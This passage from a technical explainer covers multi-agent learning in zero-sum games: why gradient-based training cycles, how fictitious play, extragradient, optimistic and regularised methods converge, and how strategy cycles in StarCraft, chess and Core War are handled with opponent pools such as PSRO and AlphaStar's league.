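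| Updates | Simultaneous steps | Alternating steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 50% | 60%, 50% |
| 4 | 51%, 37% | 52%, 40% |
| 8 | 32%, 48% | 40%, 51% |
| 12 | 46%, 74% | 49%, 60% |
| 16 | 82%, 56% | 60%, 48% |

The matcher starts out favouring heads, so the opponent moves towards tails. The matcher follows, and the opponent moves back towards heads. After about 16 updates they have completed roughly one circuit, but simultaneous steps have more than tripled their distance from the equilibrium. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the spiral eventually reaches these limits. From then on, each player spends long stretches playing almost all heads or almost all tails.

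This is hard to see from the reward alone. After 16 simultaneous updates, the matcher earns 0.08 points per round on average, close to the game's value of zero. But an opponent who always showed tails would now win 0.64 points per round from it, up from 0.2 at the start.

### The recurrence theorem

Circling also occurs in other games and with learning rules other than gradient steps. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of methods called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what each of its actions would have earned so far. It then plays the mix of actions whose average total is highest after subtracting a penalty, which stops the mix from jumping to a single action. One choice of penalty gives a form of gradient ascent. Another gives multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability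 is proportional to the exponential of its total.

The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions with positive probability. Matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the earlier attacker-defender example all meet this condition. If both players learn in continuous time by methods from this family, almost every path is Poincaré recurrent, meaning it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties, or if one side's reward is rescaled so that r₂ = −c·r₁ + d with c positive.

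The proof combines two facts, the first of which is that the motion preserves volume. A player's running totals grow at a rate that depends on the opponent's mix, not its own. So a cloud of starting points, plotted by the differences between each player's totals, may change shape as it moves but keeps the same volume. If all these points converged to one equilibrium, the cloud would shrink.

The second fact is that a measure of the players' distance from the equilibrium never changes. In the xy game, this measure is the squared distance. For multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors, it is equivalent to the product of all six probabilities, three for each player. The product is greatest at the equilibrium, where it is 1/729. Players who start with a smaller product keep it forever, so they never reach the equilibrium. The constant product also prevents any probability from falling to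 zero, so the path stays within bounds.

Poincaré proved in 1890 that these two facts together force a return. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) states his theorem plainly. Roughly, a cloud that keeps its volume as it moves through a bounded space will eventually run out of new space, so it must overlap its earlier positions.

If no equilibrium uses every action, the players first stop using the actions that appear in no equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that the players then keep shifting among the remaining actions. They settle only if the game has just one equilibrium, in which each player always chooses the same action. In larger games, training can also cycle between whole policies, as researchers have seen in StarCraft.

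### Fictitious play and average behaviour

Although the current policies circle, their averages often converge. The classic example is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the opponent's past action frequencies. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the players' action frequencies approach the set of equilibria.

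In rock-paper-scissors with one point for a win, suppose both players open with rock and, when two actions look equally good, stay with the one they played last. They will both play paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. Each run is three rounds longer than the one before because it has to outweigh a longer history. After the opening round and 100 runs, or 15,151 rounds in all, each player has played rock 33.3% of the time, paper 34.0% and scissors 32.7%. An opponent who knew only these frequencies could gain at most 0.007 points per round. But both players have just played paper 300 times in a row, and an opponent who expected paper throughout that run would have won every round of it.

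The general reason why averages converge is a short calculation with regret. A player's regret after T rounds is the amount by which its best single action would have beaten what it actually earned, given what the opponent did. Adding up the two players' regrets cancels their actual earnings, which sum to zero. What remains is how much a best response would earn against each player's average policy. As Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, show in a lemma, this gives

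sum of the two average policies' exploitabilities = (regret₁ + regret₂)/T.

Many learning methods keep regret down to about √T against any opponent, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero. The equation says nothing about the current policies, which may go on circling. (Fictitious play has no such guarantee against an arbitrary opponent, and Robinson's proof takes a different route.)

With gradient steps, whether the average converges depends on whether the players update simultaneously or in turn, and on whether their strategies are bounded. Gidel and colleagues proved that in the xy game, where x and y can grow without limit, the average of simultaneous steps diverges along with the steps themselves. The average of alternating steps converges. Bounded strategies, such as probabilities, make convergence easier. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear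 Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average of alternating steps approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/T in matrix games whose equilibrium gives every action some probability. The paper's numerical search for worst cases suggests that the rate for simultaneous steps is only 1/√T.

Fictitious play can be far slower. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that its error always falls at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. The rock-paper-scissors example fits his conjecture, since the average is exploitable by 0.066 after 166 rounds and by a tenth of that after about 90 times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan refuted one version of the conjecture in 2014 with a game in which an adversary breaks every tie. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted the other version with a game that has ten actions per player and no ties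 after the first round, where the error falls only as t^(−1/3).

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono then gave a computer-checked proof, in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026), that no fixed power of t bounds the error in all games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the error after t rounds falls as t^(−1/k). With k = 8, each player has 76 actions, and making the error ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many rounds. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly adds actions that make the players go through longer and longer stretches of the smaller game. The slow convergence is partly due to the players updating in discrete steps. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), Harris proved in 1998 that fictitious play in continuous time converges at a rate of 1/t.

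The average may also never settle on one mix. Suppose a player wins a point for guessing which of two sides the opponent picks, but the opponent can give up a fixed quarter of a point instead of picking. The opponent does best to give up the quarter point, and the guesser is then safe with any mix that picks each side between 25% and 75% of the time. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in such games the average never converges to any one of these mixes, however the players break ties. This does little harm, since every mix in the range is equally safe. A more serious limitation is that even the average can fail to converge if the game changes over time. Fiez and colleagues showed this with games whose payoffs vary periodically while the equilibrium stays fixed.

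### Why averaging is awkward for neural networks

Averaging a neural network's parameters does not average its behaviour, so a network is harder to average than a table of probabilities. Suppose a network has one parameter θ and shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If θ is 0 for half of training and 4 for the other half, the network shows heads 50% of the time in the first half and 98% in the second, or 74% on average. With the average parameter, θ = 2, it would show heads 88% of the time. In a deep network, averaging two good sets of parameters may produce a network that doesn't play sensibly.

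Averaging the action probabilities in each state does not work in games of many steps either. Suppose one policy always enters a room and attacks there, while another never enters it but would wait if it did. A player who picks one of these policies at random before each game always attacks when in the room, but a policy that averages their action probabilities attacks only half the time it is there.

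To average policies correctly, designers must either keep many old networks and draw one for each game, or train a second network to imitate them all. Heinrich and colleagues took the second approach in fictitious self-play, which adapts fictitious play to games of many steps. Training against an opponent pool uses part of the same idea, because the learner faces a mixture of past policies. However, designers normally end up using the latest policy, which the theorems about averages do not cover. Researchers therefore look for methods with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the current policy itself approaches equilibrium.

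### Extragradient and optimistic updates

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, has the players look ahead before they move. Each first works out where an ordinary step would take both of them:

x̃ = x − hy and ỹ = y + hx.

Then both go back to where they were and take a real step, using the slopes at the look-ahead point:

x′ = x − hỹ = (1 − h²)x − hy

y′ = y + hx̃ = (1 − h²)y + hx.

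When these are squared and added, the mixed terms cancel as before, and the squared distance changes by the factor

(1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴,

which is less than 1 for any h between 0 and 1. In effect, each player responds to where the other is about to be, which turns the step slightly inwards. In the matching pennies example, 16 extragradient updates bring the players to 52% and 48% heads. The price is that every step requires two slope calculations.

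Optimistic updates avoid most of this cost by reusing the previous slope. Each player assumes that the slope will change again by as much as it just did:

x′ = x − 2hy + hy₋₁ and y′ = y + 2hx − hx₋₁,

where x₋₁ and y₋₁ are the numbers from one step earlier. For h below ½, the squared distance in the xy game eventually shrinks by a factor of (1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2 per step, which for small h is almost the same as for extragradient. The next table compares all four methods with h = 0.1, starting at a distance of 1.

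| Method | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 145 |
| Alternating | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | 0.006 |

Much of this work grew out of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that with optimistic updates the current point, not only the average, comes close to equilibrium in games with payoff xᵀAy and unconstrained x and y. Zhang and Yu later worked out exactly which step sizes make both methods converge in such games.

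Convergence can still be slow if the payoff is much steeper in some directions than in others. Let κ be the ratio of the steepest slope to the flattest. Zhang and Yu found that, with the best settings and a large κ, extragradient multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 1 − 2/κ² per step. With κ = 100, it takes about 5,000 steps to reduce the distance to 37% of its starting value.

In matrix games, where players choose probabilities, Cai and colleagues report that the current policy under either method approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, and that this is the best possible bound for these two methods across all games. Adding a pull back towards the starting point that fades over time improves the rate to 1/T. Under an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, the current policy can take arbitrarily long to converge in some games, although the average policy converges at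 a rate of 1/T.

Cai and colleagues found a way to turn the good average into a good current policy. Each player runs a learning algorithm in the background and plays the average of all the policies the algorithm has produced so far. The algorithm needs the payoffs its actions would have earned against the latest policy from the opponent's algorithm, but the player only sees payoffs against the opponent's average. Because payoffs in a matrix game are linear in the opponent's mix of actions, the player can calculate the missing payoffs. For example, ten times the payoffs from round 10, minus nine times those from round 9, gives the payoffs against the tenth policy from the opponent's algorithm. The policies played approach equilibrium at a rate of log(d)/T, where T is the number of rounds and d is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. The method depends on linearity, and a neural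 network's behaviour is not linear in its parameters.

### Regularisation towards a reference policy

Regularisation changes the rewards by penalising each player for straying from a reference policy, such as one that chooses all its actions equally often. The penalty damps the cycling, and with small enough steps the current policies converge quickly, but to the equilibrium of the modified game.

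In the solution to the attacker-defender game from the first section, the attacker strikes left with probability 0.25 and the defender covers left with probability 0.75. We can penalize each player for deviating from a coin toss by subtracting (τ/2)(p − ½)² from its reward, where p is its probability of choosing left and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1, the solution moves to 0.324 for the attacker and 0.794 for the defender. The defender ends up further from a coin toss than in the original game because it is responding to an attacker who strikes left more often. The pair's average exploitability is about 0.06 with τ = 1 and about 0.006 with τ = 0.1.

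A weak penalty gives a more accurate solution but damps the circling less, so the players need smaller steps. In the xy game with a penalty of strength τ that pulls both players towards zero, each step of size h multiplies their squared distance from zero by (1 − hτ)² + h². With h = 0.1, the players spiral outwards unless τ is greater than about 0.05. According to Cai and colleagues, reaching an error of ε takes roughly log(1/ε)/ε steps if the designer sets the penalty's strength in advance to suit ε, but this guarantee covers only the final policy. If the penalty fades during training instead, every policy along the way has a guarantee, but the known convergence rate over T steps drops to about T^(−1/4).

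Another remedy is to keep the penalty and move the reference. After the players settle at 0.324 and 0.794, these become the new reference policies, and the players train again with τ = 1. In this example, each round leaves the players about 24% as far from the true equilibrium as they were before. Designers used this kind of scheme to train a program for the board game Stratego.

Extragradient is closely related. In the xy game its update is x′ = x − h(y + hx), an ordinary step plus a pull of strength h towards zero. The pull causes no bias here because zero is the game's equilibrium, and the players don't need to know where the equilibrium is.

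### Games with curved payoffs

In the examples so far, the players adjusted their probabilities directly. With neural networks, they adjust parameters, and the probabilities depend on these in complicated ways. The payoff is then no longer linear in what each player controls, and the optimisation problem becomes non-convex.

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied the simplest games of this type, in which a smooth function turns each player's parameters into action probabilities for an ordinary matrix game. If the matrix game has two actions per player and a single equilibrium that mixes them, continuous gradient descent-ascent runs in closed loops from any starting point where both players can reach their equilibrium probabilities. The averages of the probabilities still converge to the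 equilibrium. For sigmoid functions, as in the example with θ, they proved that players taking finite steps cannot reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

Training can also stop in the wrong place. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies starts in a region of its parameters where its probability of heads has a local peak at 40%. The opponent learns to show heads nearly always, since the matcher favours tails. The matcher then shows heads more often until it reaches the peak, where it gets stuck and loses about 60% of the rounds. Both players' gradients are then close to zero, even though the matcher could win almost every round by always showing heads. Flokas and colleagues call such points spurious equilibria. They proved that one can construct games in which training ends at a spurious equilibrium from a whole region of starting points.

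A flat learning curve is hard to interpret in a non-convex game. In a matrix game, policies that stop changing under gradient steps have normally reached an equilibrium. In a non-convex game, they may only have reached a point where no player can improve its reward by making a small change to its own policy. The convergence proofs for extragradient and optimistic updates in matrix games do not rule this out for non-convex games.

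### Convergence in Markov games

Markov games are harder than matrix games even without neural networks. The value of an action depends on what both players do later, so each player has to estimate future rewards while both policies are still changing.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the strongest result so far on the players' current policies. Two players learn during one endless game whose rules they do not know. Each sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, but never the opponent's actions. When both use Zhang's algorithm, the sum of their current policies' exploitabilities falls roughly as t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds. With high probability, this bound holds in every round at once and covers all starting states.

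Earlier methods converged more slowly or had weaker guarantees. Wei and colleagues in 2021 and Chen and colleagues in 2024 reached a rate of t^(−1/8), but only for the final policy of a learning procedure. A 2023 method by Cai and colleagues had a guarantee for every round, at a rate slightly slower than t^(−1/9). At that rate, making the error ten times smaller takes about a billion times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many for Zhang's algorithm.

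The algorithm treats each state as a small matrix game, whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with the estimated value of the next state. These games change whenever the value estimates do. If the estimates changed after every move, the game in a rarely visited state could change many times before the players returned to it. Zhang's players therefore learn from fixed estimates until they have acted at least once in every state, then adjust those estimates by at most a small amount. Meanwhile, a separate running average tracks incoming rewards, so that it can respond quickly without disturbing the policies.

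A regularisation penalty steadies the policies within each small game. It grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, which keeps all actions in use. The penalty weakens over time, but more slowly when the value estimates lag behind. If the opponent stops learning, or its policy otherwise settles, the algorithm's expected reward approaches that of a best response to that policy.

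The proof assumes that, whatever the two players do, the expected time to get from any state to any other stays below some fixed limit. Many games violate this assumption. For example, a player who never opens a door can't reach the room behind it, and a captured chess piece does not come back during the same game. The algorithm also stores a separate policy and value for every state, which is impossible in games with as many states as chess or Dota 2. The proof's bound on the number of rounds contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁹, which is 10¹⁸ for a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Nobody has proved a comparable result for two deep networks that learn from each other by policy gradients.

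## StarCraft, chess and Core War: cycles among strategies

In matching pennies, each learner's probability of showing heads cycles. Learners can also cycle among complete strategies. In StarCraft, for example, an early attack may beat a player who is still building an economy, a strong defence may beat the early attack, and a player who builds an economy may outgrow the defender. Each of these policies may be skilful and deterministic. A learner that always switches to whatever beats its latest copy will eventually return to the early attack. This cycling is easy to miss because every new version beats the last one.

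### The disc game

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, illustrate the problem with a game in which each policy is a point in a disc. Policy v = (v₁, v₂) scores

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

against policy w, and w scores the negative of this. A policy therefore beats any policy that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and loses to any that lies less than half a turn clockwise. Three points a third of a turn apart play rock-paper-scissors.

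In self-play, the direction that raises the score fastest always points clockwise. Because its steps are finite, the learner also moves outwards, as in the xy game, until it reaches the edge of the disc. Suppose the disc has a radius of 1 and each new version is on the edge, 30 degrees clockwise from the last. The middle column of the table shows how the latest version scores against earlier ones.

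| Opponent | Disc game | Disc game plus a steady gain in skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 version back | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 versions back | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 versions back | 0 | 0.6 |
| 9 versions back | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| 12 versions back | 0 | 1.2 |

The latest version beats the five before it but loses to those seven to eleven versions back, and after twelve rounds the learner is back where it started. A policy at the centre of the disc would draw with every opponent, so its exploitability is zero, but self-play moves the learner away from it.

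Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between policies of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each policy has a rating, and the score is the difference between the two ratings, so anything that helps against one opponent helps equally against all. Self-play works well in games that are mostly transitive, because an equal opponent gives the strongest learning signal. For example, under the Elo system used to rate chess players, a player 800 points ahead wins 99% of the time, and a small improvement raises its chance of winning by about 1/25 as much as it would against an equal.

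The last column of the table adds a transitive part that gives each version a lead of 0.1 over the previous one. The learner now improves in the long run but still loses to the versions eight and nine back. Progress and cycling can therefore occur together, and how much the cycling matters depends on the relative sizes of the transitive and cyclic parts.

### Spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that, in games people enjoy, cycles among strategies are largest at middling skill. They picture a game's policies as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the number of policies that beat each other in cycles as the width. The few policies at the bottom lose to almost everything. The middle contains many styles of play, each with its own counter. Near the top, skill decides most games and style matters less.

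"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of middling skill can be extremely long. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while both can still win. Then for any table of wins and losses among 2ⁿ players, however cyclic, there are policies that produce exactly those results. Each policy announces its number through its opening moves, then both players look up who is supposed to win and play accordingly. In tic-tac-toe, n is about 5.6, enough for any table of 47 policies. In Go it is at least 1,000, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. These policies lose on purpose when the table requires it, which no sensible player would do, so the theorem doesn't show that learners encounter such cycles in practice.

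Czarnecki and colleagues looked for cycles among more ordinary policies in nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players per game with two standard search programs, varying the random seed and how far the programs searched. They also included players that tried to lose. Every player played every other, which produced a large payoff table. The StarCraft II policies came from the training of AlphaStar, discussed below.

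They measured the width by Nash clustering. The first cluster contains all the policies in a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table. After removing these, they computed an equilibrium among the remaining policies to get the second cluster, and so on. If rock, paper and scissors all beat a fourth option, for example, the first cluster has three members and the second has one. Large clusters indicate many policies that counter one another. In the nine games, the clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards both ends. In Colonel Blotto, a game theorists often study in which players divide troops between battlefields, the clusters kept growing with skill.

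### How large a pool needs to be

The spinning top suggests why opponent pools help. If a pool contains an entire cluster and training produces a policy that beats every member of that cluster, the new policy must come from a better cluster. Each cluster is the set of policies used in an equilibrium among those that remain after the better clusters are removed. None of the remaining policies can gain against that equilibrium mixture. A policy that beats every member of the cluster would gain against it, so it must belong to one of the better clusters already removed.

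Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on their payoff tables. They started with a pool of the k weakest policies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with a policy that beat the pool on average. If several qualified, they chose the weakest, so that training could not succeed by lucky jumps. Small pools cycled, but pools above a critical size, which differed between games, reached the best policies in almost every experiment. No pool size prevented cycling in the disc game, while a pool of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

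If the hypothesis is right, a learner that starts from a higher level needs a smaller pool of past opponents because the spinning top is narrower there. Imitating human experts or adding a search algorithm would therefore reduce the pool needed. But a designer can't work out the required pool size from the hypothesis alone. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to find the width of the widest layer without working through the whole game tree.

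### Chess and Xiangqi

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play instead of that study's artificial policies, using over a billion games from two chess websites. They sampled 120,000 games per month from Lichess, the larger of the two. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as a single strategy. Each entry in their payoff table is one band's average result against another, with both colours counted equally.

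They used Nash clustering and also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which one band beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. If A is a table with a 1 wherever the row band beats the column band and a 0 elsewhere, the diagonal of A³ gives the number of such cycles through each band. Both measures peaked between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 in every year they studied and on both websites. When they repeated the pool experiment, training converged with pools of 50 or more, and the largest clusters were not much bigger than 50.

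The figure of 50 refers to rating bands, each of which averages the games of many people, so it does not estimate how many neural networks a chess program should store. The method may also exaggerate the spinning-top shape. Where two bands had never played each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result predicted by the players' ratings, and these predictions are purely transitive. Most games are between players in the middle of the scale, so the predictions probably fill more of the table at the extremes, where they would make cycles look rarer.

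*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found the most cycles at middling ratings. It also found a cycle among three successive versions of a program that learned by self-play. The first version beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%. The paper misnames a player in the last match, but this is the only reading that makes a cycle. Each pair played at least 100 games. If they played only 100, the second version would win 54% or more about a quarter of the time even if it and the third were equal, so the evidence that it is better than the third is weak.

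A finite set of policies can show that cycles exist, but not how common they are in the game as a whole. Balduzzi and colleagues note that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Adding one more policy may reveal a cycle. Sampling can also make cycles look more common than they are, for example if researchers train policies to exploit each other and then count the cycles. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ deterministic policies, and Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about a thousand. Their players covered a wide range of skill, but they acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee a uniform sample.

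### Policy-Space Response Oracles

A designer with a pool still has to decide how often the learner should meet each stored policy. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes the answer from game theory. It repeats four steps:

1. Let all the policies in the pool play each other, and record the results in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table as a matrix game, usually for a Nash equilibrium, which gives each policy j a weight σⱼ.
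3. Train a new policy π to maximise its average reward against this mixture, Σⱼ σⱼ · (reward of π against policy j).
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

Suppose the pool in rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock, so the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so it gets all the weight in the equilibrium of those two, and the next best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third. No policy can gain against this mixture, so it is also the equilibrium of the full game. A learner that responded only to its latest version would have gone back to rock after scissors.

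In a finite game, the method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium if every response in step 3 is an exact best response, although it may have to add a great many policies first. Deep reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the guarantee does not hold.

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) compares PSRO with simpler schemes in a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors. Players remember the last three rounds, so they can look for patterns in each other's play. Hernandez and colleagues trained networks with PPO, saved 100 versions from each training run and played them against each other.

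| Training opponents | How later versions did against earlier ones |
|---|---|
| The latest copy | Won and lost in a repeating pattern |
| Random versions from the latest half of training | Mostly beat that half, but lost to versions just outside it |
| Random versions from all of training | Beat most earlier versions |
| PSRO | Versions after the 37th lost to versions 20 to 26 |

The full history worked best here. A variant that favored recent versions went back to cycling. These patterns come from one training run per scheme, though Hernandez and colleagues describe them as typical of many runs. They also compared each scheme's whole population of saved versions, letting each side choose its best mixture. By this measure the schemes were about equal, with plain self-play slightly ahead of PSRO and the full history. They suggest that plain self-play had quickly cycled through rock, paper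 and scissors, so its population contained a counter to everything. A learner that cycles may therefore produce a useful population even if its latest policy is easy to beat.

PSRO did better when Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on Colonel Blotto and a continuous version of that game. It greatly outperformed self-play, but training against all past policies equally worked about as well. Both methods lost to a variant of PSRO in which each policy trains only against opponents it already beats or draws with. This encourages policies to specialise and makes the pool more diverse.

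Li and colleagues built JiangJun, a Xiangqi program that combines PSRO with a search algorithm. To estimate its exploitability, they trained a challenger against the finished program. The challenger won 8.41% of its games, while one trained against their standard self-play program won 25.53%. JiangJun seems harder to exploit, but a true best response would probably win more often against both programs. It would at least break even, since it could copy its opponent's strategy, and these challengers did much worse than that unless most of their games were draws.

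### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, with most of the map hidden. Each player chooses one of three races with different units: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program trained at DeepMind to play the game. The core reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In some games, an agent also earned extra reward for following a strategy sampled from human play, so the full reward is only partly mirrored.

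AlphaStar's opponent pool, which they call the league, contained frozen copies of three types of agent:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in training | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Purpose | To become the final players | To find weaknesses in the main agents | To find weaknesses in the whole league |
| Opponents | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main exploiters and main agents they can no longer beat (15%) | Current main agents, or past versions of them if the current ones are too strong | All past players |
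| Copied into the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Restarted from imitation of human play | Never | After every copy | After one copy in four, on average |

The exploiters don't need to be good all-round players. If one of them finds a trick that beats the main agents, a frozen copy of it joins the league permanently, which gives the main agents a chance to learn a defence.

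That only works if the main agents meet the copy often enough. Vinyals and colleagues therefore replaced uniform sampling with prioritised fictitious self-play. A learner A meets stored opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where C runs over all the candidates. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, the formula that Samvelyan also describes. Suppose a learner beats 99 stored opponents 95% of the time, but loses to a hundredth nine times in ten. With uniform sampling, it meets this opponent in 1% of its games and can nearly ignore it. With p = 2, it meets it in 77%. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the learner's worst result instead of its average.

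The same rule would be useless for a beginner that loses to every opponent, because it would mostly select those the beginner has no chance against. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead used f(x) = x(1 − x), which is greatest for opponents that the learner beats half the time.

They tested the parts of this scheme in smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss on both sides. The first comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose their opponents. Elo measures strength against a fixed set of test agents. The last column gives the win rate against the hardest past version to beat, averaged over training.

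| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by pure self-play learned quickly but forgot how to beat some of their earlier versions. Training only against past versions prevented this but made the agents much weaker, while mixing the two methods avoided both problems.

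The second comparison added the exploiters. Its last column compares whole leagues, each using its best mixture of players, so a higher figure means the league is harder to exploit.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both types of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Human data mattered even more than the exploiters. Without it, the main agents reached an Elo of only 149, compared with 936 for a network trained only to imitate people and 1,540 for the standard agent in these experiments. This fits the prediction that a strong starting point makes cycles easier to deal with, but imitation also helps because random exploration is very unlikely to find the long sequence of actions needed for something like an effective air force.

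Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles in the finished league, defining a cycle as three players who each beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 consisted only of main agents. Nine of the twelve agents in training were exploiters, so most groups of three would include one anyway. But if all types had added copies at the same rate, about one group in 64 would have consisted only of main agents, whereas only about one cycle in 15,000 did. The main agents mostly improved on their predecessors, while the exploiters countered each other in cycles. A count over the whole league would therefore overstate how much the main agents cycled.

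After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Its opponents didn't know who they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches don't measure how easily someone could exploit the program over repeated games.

The league requires a lot of computation. It trained twelve agents at once, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors. When *TStarBot-X* (2020) reproduced the scheme with fewer resources, a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days.

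AlphaStar's league and PSRO both train new policies against a weighted mixture of old ones. They differ mainly in the weights. PSRO gives no weight to a policy outside the pool's equilibrium, even if the current learner loses to it, whereas a learner in the league plays more often against the policies that beat it. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes the league's aim as beating every policy in the pool, not only a subset chosen by game theory. The league also trains exploiters with narrow targets, while the basic form of PSRO trains every new policy against the same mixture.

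### Digital Red Queen

Much simpler pools can also reduce cycling. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction at a time, and the last one running wins. Because code and data occupy the same memory, a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code with an instruction that stops it.

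In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly modified existing warriors, and a search algorithm kept the best warrior of each behavioural type. The aim was a new warrior that did well against the winners of the previous K rounds, which stayed unchanged, in a battle with all of them in memory at once. In a battle of N warriors, those still running share a total reward of N, spread evenly over time. With two warriors, the rewards add up to 2 as long as at least one is still running, so one's gain is the other's loss even though the sum isn't zero.

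Kumar and colleagues ran this process 96 times, starting from different human-written warriors. They counted a cycle whenever warrior a defeated b, b defeated c and c defeated a in one-on-one battles. Increasing K from 1 to 10 reduced the total number of cycles by 77%. A warrior counted as defeating another if its average reward over 20 simulated battles was higher by any margin, so some of the cycles may be due to chance. The 70% threshold in the AlphaStar count makes chance cycles less likely. The Core War count also covers only the winners from these runs.

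Warriors still improved despite the cycling. For every value of K that Kumar and colleagues tried, including 1, later warriors on average beat or tied with more of the 317 human-written warriors that they had not trained against. Training against a single fixed opponent worked much less well. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but each one did so against only 27.9% on average.

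Kumar and colleagues also report that the 96 runs converged. They listed each warrior's rewards against all the human warriors, and these lists became more similar across runs as the rounds went on, although the warriors' code did not. They compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The effect was weak and visible only in the average over many runs, and according to the fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

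Within each run, behaviour also changed more slowly over time. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new opponent makes less difference as the pool grows. Neither kind of convergence means that the warriors approached an equilibrium.

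## Simulated wrestlers and pursuit drones: training two physical opponents together

Training physical opponents raises problems that chess and StarCraft do not. A simulated wrestler has to learn to stand before it can fight, and a drone can lose by flying into a wall. Designers therefore add rewards for basic movement and penalties for accidents, but mirror few of these in the opponent's reward. The two sides may also learn at different speeds, and one can get so far ahead that the other stops learning.

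### Wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers

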